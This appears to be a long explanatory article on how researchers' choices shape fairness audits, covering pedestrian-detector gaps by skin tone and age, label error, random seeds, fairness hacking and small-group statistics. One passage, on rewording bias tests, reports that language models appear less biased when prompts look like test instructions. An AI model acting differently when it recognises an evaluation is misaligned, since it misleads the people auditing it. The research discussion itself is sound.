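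Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, acknowledged that they could not test self-driving car companies' models and data because these are not public. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) misreports the study as finding 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. That figure covers all hours, and the study's night-time result showed higher precision for darker-skinned people.

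### A skin-tone gap that disappeared

In August 2023, Li, Sarro and colleagues reported in "Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street" that eight detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, by an average of 7.52 percentage points. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* presented this as further evidence that autonomous cars are more likely to hit darker-skinned people, although neither this study nor the 2019 one measured collisions.

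The researchers then revised the paper, first as *Unveiling the Blind Spots* and later as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The detectors now missed 30.15% of light-skinned and 29.71% of dark-skinned pedestrians, a gap of 0.44 points in the opposite direction. Both versions used skin-tone labels for 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people, the same numbers that Wilson and colleagues had obtained for the BDD100K training pictures.

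The results for dry weather show where the change came from.

| Share of pedestrians missed in dry weather | Light skin, first version | Dark skin, first version | Light skin, revised | Dark skin, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Average of the other six detectors | 32.2% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 33.3% |

Two detectors produced nearly all of the original gap, and the results for the other six hardly changed between versions of the paper. The versions list different backbones (the networks that extract features from a picture), so the researchers probably replaced some of the models. The revised paper used YOLOX-X, for example, a large YOLOX model.

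A better model could explain why YOLOX missed 28% of adults in dry weather in the first version and 10% in the revision, but it less easily explains why misses fell by a third for light-skinned people and by nine-tenths for dark-skinned people. The earlier networks may have had a severe weakness, or there may have been a mistake in processing one group's results. Li and colleagues do not explain the reversal. They still write in their introduction that detectors show significant bias by skin tone, just before giving the gap of 0.44 points. They have released their data and code, so someone could settle the question by running the old and new models on the same pictures.

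The original result is too large to be due to chance. One detector had a gap of 27 points, which is many times the standard error with 789 dark-skinned people in the sample. Time of day can't explain the result either, because the published rates imply that 85% of each group appeared in daytime pictures.

The revised average can also mislead, because it combines opposite gaps that largely cancel out. The four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by an average of 2.5 points, while the four designed for pedestrians missed dark-skinned people more often, by an average of 1.6 points. A car that used only one of the detectors would still have that detector's gap.

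### Why do detectors miss children?

The revised results still show a gap of about 20 points between children and adults. All eight detectors missed children more often, by 13 to 30 points. Li and colleagues labelled only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults, but that is enough to establish a gap this large. If every label were a different child, the 95% interval would be about 16 to 24 points. If repeated sightings of the same children reduced the effective sample to 150, the interval would still be about 12 to 28 points.

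The mix of day and night pictures made the gap between children and adults look smaller. The detectors' miss rate was 22.45 percentage points higher for children than for adults by day and 25.48 points higher at night, but the overall gap was only 20.14 points. The published rates imply that only 12% of the children appeared in night-time pictures, compared with about 26% of the adults, so children were more often pictured in good light. If both groups had the adults' mix of day and night, the gap would be about 23 points.

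Li and colleagues conclude that low light worsens the bias against children, but the 3-point increase at night could easily be chance. Their night-time collection contained only 68 children, and pictures from BDD100K added about three more. With so few children, one detector's miss rate has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Averaging eight detectors reduces this only partly, because they were all tested on the same children.

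An obvious explanation for the age gap is that children are smaller. A camera that shows a 1.7-metre adult as 85 pixels tall at a distance of 20 metres will show a 1.1-metre child as 55 pixels tall. If the detector needs 50 pixels, it can find the adult from 34 metres away but the child only from 22. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers those 12 metres in less than a second, but it may need that time to brake.

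Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tended to occupy small boxes. They did not compare children with adults in boxes of the same size, so their results can't show how much of the gap is due to size. They also labelled only pictures that contained people at least 50 pixels tall. If they applied that limit to each person, a child had to be closer to the camera than an adult to be included, and the gap between a child and an adult at the same distance could be larger than 20 points.

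In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Martim Brandão tried to separate age from size by using only near views of people who were mostly visible. On average, the 33 older detectors he tested missed children more often than adults by 4 percentage points. The average gap was 7 points for the 24 best detectors, all of which missed children more often, but six of the nine weakest did not. Only about 41 of the 589 boxes (7%) showed children, so missing one more child raised a detector's miss rate for children by more than 2 points. Using near views also reduces differences in size but doesn't remove them. Brandão suggests that the gap may also arise because children run, play and bend down more than adults do, and because few children appeared in the training pictures.

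Knowing how much a person's size in the picture matters would help an engineer choose a remedy. If children and adults of the same height in pixels were equally easy to detect, a sharper camera might solve the problem. If children were still harder to detect, the detector might need training on more pictures of children. Even if size explains the gap, the gap is still a safety problem. Adjusting for height in pixels means comparing a child 20 metres away with an adult 31 metres away, and the car has to stop for the child at 20 metres.

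Body size is a mediator because it is part of how being a child affects detection, so adjusting for it removes some of the effect the audit is meant to measure. Distance would be a confounder if the children in the test happened to stand farther away than the adults, and adjusting for it would make the comparison fairer.

A 20-point gap in miss rates per picture does not imply the same gap in collisions. Brandão points out that a car gets several pictures of a pedestrian as it approaches, and that most self-driving cars also use lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The most accurate detector in his study missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it missed fewer children than the next best. A company that chose a detector only for its small gap between children and adults could put more children at risk.

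### Posture and hidden legs

Much larger datasets can reveal other conditions that matter. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using the recorded positions of each person's joints. The table gives the average increase in the miss rate at one confidence threshold.

| Pedestrians missed more often | Compared with | Increase in miss rate |
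|---|---|---|
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden | The same joint visible | 21.1 points |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | The same joint visible | 12.2 points |
| An eye, ear or the nose hidden | The same feature visible | 4.7 points |
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 points |
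| Arms straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 points |

People seen from the side are often crossing the road, so that gap is itself a safety problem. Any of these conditions could also confound a comparison between demographic groups. For example, if one group more often appeared behind parked cars, detectors would miss its members more often even if they looked like everyone else.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues checked whether people's size in the image explained their results by repeating the analysis on only those more than 110 pixels tall. All the gaps stayed in the same direction, and the average gaps for posture and viewing angle changed by less than 1.5 points. A similar check would be useful for the gap between children and adults. It would preferably use several narrow height bands, because children could still be smaller than adults within a broad one.

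However, the conditions may confound one another, because people who stand still with their legs together may be waiting in a crowd, where other people block the view of their legs. If their lower-body joints were hidden 15 percentage points more often than those of people walking, that alone would produce about 3 points of the 6.8-point gap. Producing the whole gap would take a 32-point difference. With nearly 200,000 pedestrians, chance is no longer the main concern, but a large sample doesn't separate the effect of standing still from the effect of standing in a crowd.

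### Guessing who is in the picture

None of these street pictures came with the pedestrians' own statements of their age, gender or ethnicity, so annotators had to judge from appearance. Random mistakes usually shrink a gap, because they mix the groups. If the mistakes have nothing to do with how easy someone is to detect,

measured gap = true gap × (share of first group labelled correctly + share of second group labelled correctly − 1)

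where each share is the proportion of people given a label who really belong to that group. If 10% of the people under each label belong to the other group, a 10-point gap will appear as 8 points.

The effect can be much larger when one group is small. Children made up 3% of the pedestrians that Li and colleagues labelled. Suppose annotators mistake 2% of adults for children and 10% of children for adults. Among 1,000 pedestrians, they will correctly label 27 of the 30 children but also label 19 adults as children. More than 40% of the pedestrians labelled as children will then be adults, and a true gap of 20 points will look like 12.

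Two annotators labelled each picture independently, and a third person helped to settle disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The values for age ranged from 0.83 to 0.93. These are good scores, but they are hard to interpret when a group is rare. If 3% of pedestrians are children, a kappa of 0.85 means that the annotators agree on 99% of all pedestrians, but on only about 26 of the 30 in every 1,000 that each labels as children. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since both annotators may take the same tall teenager for an adult. Brandão labelled all his pictures himself, so agreement between annotators can't be measured for them.

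Leaving out difficult cases can distort a gap as well. Li and colleagues have 20,115 age labels but only 16,070 gender labels. In the night-time collection, 39% of the pedestrians with an age label have no gender label. If everyone with a gender label also has an age label, the published rates imply that detectors missed about 38% of the people without a gender label, compared with 21% of those with one. The reported gap between women and men is 1.2 points, but it would be 2.6 points if 60% of the unlabelled people were women and 0.4 points if 40% were.

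Skin tone is even harder to judge from a street picture. When Wilson and colleagues began labelling, the same annotator sometimes gave different answers about the same person, so they kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. Three crowd workers then judged each of the 4,979 such people in the training pictures, and the researchers kept the 3,513 for whom at least two workers agreed on a skin-tone label. The share of darker-skinned people was similar to that in the pictures the researchers had labelled themselves, which is reassuring, but mistakes in opposite directions could also produce similar totals.

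Labelling mistakes can create a gap when the annotators and the detector both make more errors under the same conditions. Suppose a detector again finds 95% of people by day and 75% at night, regardless of skin tone. A test contains 800 light-skinned and 200 dark-skinned people, half of each group filmed at night. If annotators label 20% of the light-skinned people filmed at night as dark-skinned, the detector will appear to find 86% of light-skinned people and 82% of dark-skinned people, a 4-point gap caused entirely by the labelling mistakes.

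Some researchers now state that their labels record appearance. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled faces in 16,256 pictures by perceived sex and perceived ethnicity (four groups), and found that face detection was notably worse for Black people. Perceived labels suit this task because a detector can respond only to what is in the picture. They are less suitable for claims about how a system treats people who identify with a group, because an annotator would place some of those people in a different group.

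### Should the gap be adjusted?

Adjusting for test conditions helps find the cause of a gap. According to *ICON²* (2023), earlier fairness studies of driving scenes had only observed gaps, for example by skin tone, and lacked a consistent way to separate out confounders. An auditor can look for conditions that make detection difficult, check which of them are more common for one group, and then compare the groups with those conditions held constant.

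The argument against adjustment is that people experience the conditions as well as the detector. In the example at the start of this section, the adjusted gap is zero. But if the second group includes many night-shift workers who walk in the dark more often, a car will still miss 17% of them and 9% of the first group, even though the detector is equally bad for both groups at night. If that group appears in more night-time pictures only because the film crew arrived late, the 8-point gap exists only in the dataset.

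An unadjusted gap matches the gap people experience only if the test has the same mix of conditions as their daily lives, which street pictures rarely guarantee. To estimate how often a car will miss each group, an auditor should weight the results by where and when members of that group walk, which may require a travel survey. An engineer testing whether the detector itself responds differently to the groups should instead compare them under the same conditions.

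Even the adjusted gap can depend on the mix of day and night chosen for the adjustment. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed women 0.1 percentage points more often than men by day and 3.4 points more often at night. If 20% of walks take place at night, the adjusted gap is about 0.7 points, and if half do, it is about 1.7. Statisticians call this an interaction because the gap itself changes with the lighting. An audit should report day and night separately, with the number of people in each group, so that a city with long winter nights can calculate its own figure.

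Researchers can avoid much of this argument by asking every participant to walk the same route by day and at night, at the same distances from the camera. A simulator offers even more control because it can change a pedestrian's skin tone while keeping their clothes, posture and position the same, although the result then applies to computer-generated people. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) combined photographs with the driving simulator CARLA to study gender, skin tone and body size in darkness and fog.

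Researchers can also change the training data and keep the test pictures the same. Moussi and colleagues left one ethnic group at a time out of the training set, and the disparity grew most when they left out Black people. Lighting or posture in the test pictures can't explain that increase, because the pictures were the same for every model.

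## How much do the researcher's choices change the answer?

Two researchers can analyse the same test results and disagree about whether a system is fair, because the analysis involves choices that the data don't settle. Suppose 1,000 people each give a robot one command. It understands 720 of 800 white people (90%), 126 of 150 Black people (84%), 42 of 45 Asian people (93%) and 3 of 5 people from other groups (60%).

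| How the researcher handles the groups | Reported gap |
|---|---|
| Compare the best-served and worst-served of all four groups | 33 points |
| The same, leaving out groups of fewer than 10 people | 9 points |
| The same, leaving out groups of fewer than 50 people | 6 points |
| Compare white people with everyone else | 4.5 points |

All four figures are correct. The largest depends on two failures among five people, and the smallest averages the Black participants' result with the better result for Asian participants. If the company accepts gaps below 5 points, the robot passes only the last comparison. A different threshold could change every row again, just as one shrank the hospital robot's gap from 10 points to 3.

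*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that researchers commonly exclude minorities when preparing data, and that such decisions affect both fairness measures and comparisons between models.

### Running every combination of choices

In a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, researchers list the defensible options at each step and run every combination. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, used the method to study predictions, based on census data, of which low-income Americans had public health insurance. They listed nine design decisions, such as which type of model to use, whether to group ages into bands, and what cutoff turns a score into a decision, and the combinations produced 61,440 models.

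The fairness score is the largest gap between any two racial groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. It is 0 if all groups have the same rates, and 1 if a rate is 100% in one group and 0% in another. The 61,440 scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Accuracy was only weakly related to fairness (a correlation of 0.19), so choosing the most accurate model would not have determined the fairness score.

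Simson and colleagues then changed only how they evaluated each model. They compared either all nine racial groups with one another or white people with everyone else, kept or dropped small groups, and used either the full test set or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles alone. This gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 evaluations per model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 in the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 in another.

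Much of this spread probably comes from tiny groups. The smallest of the nine made up about one in 10,000 people in the data. When a group has a single member with public insurance, its true positive rate can only be 0% or 100%, and that group will usually determine any score based on the largest gap. The choice of how to divide the data into training and test sets accounted for 37.5% of the variation in scores, more than any other design decision. The combination of this decision and the choice of cutoff accounted for another 31.3%. One cutoff gave the least fair models with one way of dividing the data and the fairest, on average, with all the others. The only plausible reason seems to be that each division puts a different handful of people from the smallest groups in the test set. The researchers repeated the analysis with five random seeds and got a similar spread, but this would also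 happen if chance were responsible.

The range also includes choices that few people would defend. For example, Simson and colleagues included dropping small groups to show its effect, though they strongly discourage it. A multiverse analysis shows how much the answer depends on the options listed, and it weights good and bad options equally. It is most useful for finding the decisions that matter, and a random 1% of the combinations, about 600 models, identified almost the same important decisions as the full grid.

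### Training the same model again

A random seed is a number that fixes the random steps in training, such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples. Changing the seed produces a slightly different model from the same data. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, investigated which of these steps affects gaps between groups. They trained small neural networks to predict high incomes and tracked the gap between women and men after each pass through the data.

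When 50 networks had different starting values but processed the data in the same order, their fairness gaps rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. When the networks had the same starting values but different orders, the correlation was 0.04. The order matters because the last examples processed have the most influence on the finished model, and decisions about under-represented groups are the least stable. High-earning women were the smallest group in the training data, and the share of them whose predictions changed during training was almost twice as large as in any other group.

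Someone could exploit this. Ganesh and colleagues could widen or narrow the gap by reordering the training data for one final pass, with little change in overall performance. An auditor who examined the training data would find nothing missing or added.

They also found a way to measure the variation that takes less computation. The gaps after successive passes through the data in a single training run were distributed much like the final gaps from 200 separate runs, so testing 50 saved versions of one model gave similar information to training 50 models. This may not work for large language models, which often process most of their training data only once.

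Larger models can also vary with the random seed. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobooks, each time with a different random seed. The six versions' error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on ordinary audiobook speech. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, they differed by 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest here.

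The researchers also varied how strongly the model compresses audio. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For gaps by age and gender, compression accounted for about 90%. With 960 hours of more varied training data, the seed mattered much less.

Their results give a rule for comparing two systems that someone has trained only once. If the gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so

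smallest convincing difference = 1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ

For ethnicity, σ was 0.108, with disparity measured as the gap in error rate between the best-served and worst-served groups divided by the overall error rate. The smallest convincing difference between two systems is therefore 0.30. If both have an overall error rate of 5%, their gaps would have to differ by 1.5 percentage points. This σ is a rough estimate because it comes from only six seeds.

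Ginjala and colleagues also report that the error rate for Black speakers varied across seeds by 4.68 points, 2.7 times the width of the usual 95% interval for one run. However, that interval, like those in their earlier comparison of nine models, doesn't account for who was speaking. If the intraclass correlation within speakers were 0.2, accounting for it would widen the interval to about 5.5 points, so the choice of speakers could matter as much as the seed.

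Some models hardly depend on the random seed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) ran a method for reducing bias in an early warning system with 20 seeds on about 42,000 records, and each group's results were practically identical across seeds. The method used logistic regression, a simple model whose training normally reaches the same solution from any starting point.

The choice of training records can matter even when the random seed doesn't. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) trained models to guess people's occupations from short biographies. They drew 50 samples at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies) and trained one model on each sample. In the smaller samples, most models recognised male surgeons more often than female surgeons, but some did the opposite, so a company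 with a single sample of 10,000 could have reported either result.

Jourdan and colleagues attribute this instability to small training and test sets, but their design can't separate the two effects because each model was tested on 30% of its own sample. A sample of 10,000 biographies leaves about 15 female surgeons in the test set. If the model recognises 30% of surgeons, the gap has a standard error of about 13 points with so few women, so it could reverse direction without any change in the model.

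Averaging over many runs helps, and some researchers already do it. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) ran each method 20 times with random splits of the data, following earlier work. Papers should report the spread as well as the average, because a company will normally use only one of the resulting models.

### Would another model have made the same decision?

Retraining also changes decisions about individuals. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained many models on resampled versions of the same training data and counted how often they agreed about each person. Self-consistency is the probability that two of these models, picked at random, make the same decision:

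self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

where B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers that predict "no" and "yes". With 101 models, it is 1 if they all agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. At least 87 of the 101 must agree for it to reach 0.75.

For each task and type of model, Cooper and colleagues usually divided the data in ten ways and trained 101 models on each division, or 1,010 in total. The tasks came from standard fairness benchmarks, including German and Taiwanese credit records, old and new census data on income, and hundreds of thousands of American mortgage applications. They also included COMPAS, records of American defendants that researchers use to predict who will reoffend. For about a quarter of the people in the COMPAS test data, random forest models were split almost evenly on whether they would reoffend, so a defendant's prediction could depend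 entirely on which model a court used.

Which group had the higher error rate also varied between models. One model made errors on 40.5% of non-white defendants and 31.5% of white defendants. Another, with almost the same overall error rate, made errors on 35.2% of non-white defendants and 42.2% of white defendants. These are extreme cases out of 1,010, and the two models had different test sets, so part of the difference comes from who was tested.

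Cooper and colleagues then combined the models by majority vote and withheld a decision when self-consistency was below 0.75. Most benchmarks were close to fair without any method for reducing bias, typically with gaps of no more than about 3 percentage points. The main exception was the old census data. On COMPAS, the gaps were already small when they averaged over the individual models. They concluded that many published methods were designed to fix unfairness that appeared only because researchers had tested just a few models.

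The error rates behind this conclusion are inconsistent. A model's overall error rate is a weighted average of its false positive and false negative rates, so it must lie between them, but in the COMPAS results it is higher than both.

| COMPAS, average of 100,100 models | Non-white | White |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| Published false positive rate | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Published false negative rate | 18.5% | 20.7% |
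| False positive rate, recalculated | 29% | 20% |
| False negative rate, recalculated | 38% | 53% |

The two published rates add up to the overall error rate, so they are shares of everyone in the group. A false positive rate should be a share of only the people who did not reoffend. The recalculated rows use assumed reoffending rates of 49% for non-white defendants and 39% for white defendants, roughly the rates in commonly used versions of the data. With these rates, the gaps are about 9 and 15 points instead of 2. The published rates for German credit and Texas mortgages also add up to the overall error rate. This does not affect the overall error rates or the disagreement between models, but the claim that most benchmarks are close to fair needs to be checked with the usual definitions.

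Even if the claim holds, it does not show that deployed systems are fair. Cooper and colleagues trained their own models on the COMPAS data and did not test the commercial program that produced the original scores. A court or bank also uses one model, and the people it treats unfairly are not helped by other models that might have erred in the opposite direction. Withholding decisions improves the figures partly by removing the hardest cases. With random forests on COMPAS, a cutoff of 0.75 would leave almost half the people without a decision, and someone else would have to decide their cases, perhaps less fairly.

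The work by Cooper and colleagues undermines a common kind of study, in which researchers train a few models, report a gap and then show that their method closes it. Small benchmarks are particularly unreliable. The German credit task had about 600 usable records, and even with 1,001,000 models, they still considered the error estimates highly variable.

### Fairness hacking

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) is named after the practice of searching through groups or measures and reporting only those that give the desired verdict. The researchers trained a model on an American survey to predict how much healthcare people use, then compared Black and white people on 12 fairness measures. Four indicated bias against white people and eight against Black people.

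The 12 measures overlap and answer different questions, so the eight-to-four split should not be read as a vote. For example, the false positive rate and the true negative rate always add up to 100%. But a company or a critic could pick one of the 12 and present it as the result.

The best-known dispute over fairness measures concerned COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more likely than white people to have received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both statements can be true when the two groups reoffend at different rates, as in the example of predicting falls among younger and older patients. Meding and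 Hagendorff do not accuse either side of fairness hacking, but the case shows how easily someone could do it.

The survey example also shows how testing more groups can hide a gap. Tested on its own, the 12-point gap in true positive rate between Black and white people was statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8 points. After a Bonferroni correction for testing all 134 yes-or-no attributes in the survey, the interval ran from -9.3 to 33.4 points, so the gap was no longer significant. A company could therefore make a racial gap statistically insignificant by adding 133 attributes that nobody had complained about. Auditors should decide which groups matter before counting the tests to correct for.

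The same freedom can make a system look unfair. A critic of the robot at the start of this section could report the 33-point gap without mentioning that the worst-served group had only five members. Someone with access to 134 attributes could search them for the largest gap and publish it without disclosing the other comparisons.

Researchers can choose a test that makes their results look better without intending to. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) evaluated eight ways of using language models to reduce bias, first on artificially balanced test sets and then on random samples of 512 people from the old census data. The three measures of unfairness were 36%, 50% and 138% higher on the random samples, which may explain why earlier studies with balanced sets had reported promising results. Some of the increase may occur because such measures are biased upward in small groups, and a random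 sample of 512 from these data includes only about 72 non-white people.

Developers can also improve one measure at the expense of another. When Jourdan and colleagues removed names and gendered words from the biographies, their models classified more women as surgeons. The models recognised a larger share of the female surgeons, but a smaller share of the women they classified as surgeons really were surgeons. Whether the change helped or hurt women therefore depends on the measure.

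### Rewording a bias test

For language models, the wording of the prompt is another choice. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronouns six open models associated with physical attributes such as long hair. One prompt began "The word that immediately comes to mind", and another replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun". They measured the change as

shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

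where each change is in the pronoun's share of the probability. If "he" falls from 70% to 30% and "they" rises from 10% to 50%, the shift is 0.4.

Most models had an average shift of around 0.5. Prompts that mentioned gender or looked like test instructions made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When the researchers made similar changes to two published bias tests, the scores shifted significantly and sometimes reversed. A model may therefore seem less biased in an obvious test of gender bias than in ordinary use. But asking for a gendered pronoun is a different question from asking for a word, so some of the shift is reasonable.

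*BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models about 200 statements, using five wordings with the same meaning. Each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points depending on the wording. Some of this variation is random, because models can give different answers to the same prompt. Across three wordings, an average of 10.5% of answers changed at least once, compared with 6.3% when the researchers sent an identical prompt three times. The ranking of the models was mostly stable.

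*BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of social stereotypes in Bangladesh, gave similar results. Across three wordings, GPT-4.1-mini's bias score ranged from 0.26 to 0.48 in English and from 0.14 to 0.40 in Bangla. Every score was on the stereotyped side of zero. In Bangla, however, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with one wording and the most biased with another, although the researchers ran most of its tests for that second wording on different software.

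Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning seems to change the size of a bias more than its direction. A single prompt can therefore reveal a large bias, but it is weak evidence that one model is slightly fairer than another. It makes sense to use many wordings and report the range of results, as with names in a résumé audit.

### Preregistration and publication bias

The simplest protection against fairness hacking is to choose the groups, the measure and the rule for small groups before seeing the results. Researchers who preregister a study publish these choices in advance, so readers can compare the plan with the final report. Meding and Hagendorff recommend preregistration for fairness research, but it still seems rare.

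*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models, registered its plans in October 2026, including its hypotheses, its rule for replication and a list of what it will not test. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which examines whether bias benchmarks measure what they are meant to, lists its departures from a plan registered that April. The researchers amended the plan after three days, dropped one of three models and cancelled a check by human reviewers. They then withdrew the claims that depended on that check and labelled later analyses as exploratory. Without the registered plan, readers would have had little chance of noticing these changes.

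Preregistration offers less protection when the data are already public. Researchers can analyse the old census data first, then register the plan that gave the most favourable result. A plan is more convincing if they register it before recruiting participants or collecting new test data.

Publication bias arises when a study's result affects whether it is published. No study seems to have measured it in fairness research, so nobody knows how many audits remain unpublished or whether they tend to find gaps. Academics may find it easier to publish a large gap or a successful remedy, while companies have reason to publish audits that find no gap and keep the others private. These two biases might not cancel out, because they could affect different systems.

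The indirect evidence is concerning. Ganesh and colleagues cite a re-examination of methods for reducing bias in models trained on clinical texts, which found no significant improvement after allowing for random variation in training. Cooper and colleagues tried to repeat the experiments in many well-known theoretical papers on fairness and almost always failed, because the code was unavailable. The original results may still be right, but other researchers can't check how much they depended on the random seed, the data split or the choice of measure.

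## Which methods work when a group is small?

Retesting on new people settles many doubtful results, but some groups are too small to provide them. Suppose a company tests its household robot on thousands of people, of whom only 12 have a stammer. The robot understands 90% of people overall but only 7 of these 12, or 58%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the group's rate runs from 28% to 85%. The company can report that interval, find more people who stammer, or use a statistical method that draws more information from the 12 it has.

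### Shrinking a group of 12

Shrinkage pulls a small group's noisy result towards a value predicted from the other data. In its simplest form, that value is the overall rate:

estimate = overall rate + w × (group's own rate − overall rate)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, σ² is the variance of a single result, and n is the number of people in the group. The weight w is close to 1 for a large group, so its estimate stays close to its own result, and close to 0 for a tiny one.

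Suppose the true rates of different groups typically lie about 5 percentage points from 90%, so τ² is 0.05² = 0.0025. A single result has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the average of 12 results has a variance of 0.09/12 = 0.0075. The weight is then 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0075) = 0.25, and the estimate for people who stammer is 90 − 0.25 × 32, or 82%.

For a typical group of 12, shrinking scores towards the average cuts the standard error from 8.7 points to 4.3. Without shrinkage, that precision would take 48 people. It works because most groups of 12 with very low scores were partly unlucky, so moving their scores up usually brings them closer to the truth.

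But suppose the robot stops listening whenever a speaker pauses, and its true success rate for people who stammer is 60%. No other group has this problem, so the other groups' results contain no information about it. Over many studies of 12 people, the raw rate would average 60% and the shrunken estimate 82.5%. The 95% interval around the company's estimate of 82% runs from 74% to 91%, which excludes the true rate. Even with 144 people from the group, the shrunken estimate would average 66%.

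The raw count of 7 out of 12 suggested that the robot understands fewer than 90% of people who stammer. If it understood 90%, a count of 7 or fewer would occur only about once in 230 tests. Readers can't tell this from the shrunken estimate of 82% alone, so a study that uses shrinkage should print the raw count beside the estimate.

### Structured regression

An overall average is a crude prediction for a group such as Hispanic women over 80. Herlihy and colleagues predict each group's performance from its attributes instead:

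predicted rate = θ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a fact about the group, and the matching θ is the effect of that fact. In the diabetes data, four racial categories, four age bands and two genders make 32 combined groups. The model has an effect for each of the ten attribute values, a separate correction for each of the 32 groups, and effects for seven other facts, such as the average number of recent hospital stays. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore draws on all the Hispanic patients, all the women and all the patients over 80, as well as the six patients who are all three.

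The computer chooses the effects that make this total as small as possible:

sum over groups of (predicted rate − observed rate)² / (σ²/n) + λ × sum of |θ|

The first part gives large groups more weight, and the second penalizes every effect. If λ is zero, each group gets its own observed rate, and if λ is very large, every group gets the same rate. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the model to nine-tenths of the data, check it on the remaining tenth, and repeat this for each tenth.

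This drawback is greatest for small groups. With the other effects held fixed, the formula gives a group its own correction only if the group's result differs from the prediction by more than λσ²/2n. This threshold is inversely proportional to the group's size. If it is 1 point for a group of 300, it is 25 points for a group of 12, and the correction includes only the part of the difference above it. The model would therefore estimate the robot's 32-point shortfall for people who stammer as 7 points.

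Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on 73,988 admissions to 130 American hospitals. The system they evaluated predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and they scored it on six measures, including accuracy and the false negative rate. They treated each group's scores in the full data as the truth, drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions, and tried to recover those scores from each sample. A quarter of the 32 groups had fewer than ten patients in a sample, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

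Structured regression came much closer to the truth than the groups' own rates did. The paper calls the improvement "particularly dramatic" for groups of 25 or fewer, but shows it only in a chart, without numbers. Two older shrinkage methods, one of them a version of the formula used for the robot, did about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from shrinkage itself rather than the model's details. Regression tended to be slightly better for small groups, and the older approach slightly better for large ones.

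The confidence intervals improved less. They were up to 20% narrower than the ordinary ones, equivalent to sampling at most about 56% more people, and they contained the true rate about as often as they should. But that coverage is an average over all the groups, so it doesn't guarantee a good interval for one small group with an unusual problem. A rival method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true rate too often.

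The same kind of model can test whether a combined group fares worse than its separate attributes predict. Herlihy and colleagues applied it to Koenecke and colleagues' speech recognition data. They found strong evidence of an extra effect of race and gender combined (p < 0.001) when they treated all 4,282 snippets as independent, but the evidence disappeared when they averaged the snippets for each of the 105 speakers. They rightly conclude that an extra effect may exist but that these data can't establish it.

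The test can also give false positives. In one partly simulated dataset, performance depended only on how many diagnoses patients had, yet the test gave a p-value below 0.001 for a combined effect of age and race.

### A different test for small groups

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, keep each group separate and adapt the test to the group's size. They mainly study the difference between the rate of favourable decisions inside a group and the rate outside it. The method starts by counting the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group.

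If all four counts are at least 30, the method uses a Wald test, which compares the gap with its standard error. If any count is below 30, it uses a Bayesian estimate instead. This starts from a prior, which describes which values are plausible before anyone sees the data. The default is a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats every possible split between the four outcomes as equally plausible. The method adds the four counts to the prior to get an updated distribution, draws many possible splits from it, and calculates the gap for each. The middle 95% of these gaps form a credible interval, and the method reports a violation if that interval excludes zero.

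The table shows both intervals for a model that uses the old American census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. A negative gap means the model predicts a high income less often for the group than for everyone else.

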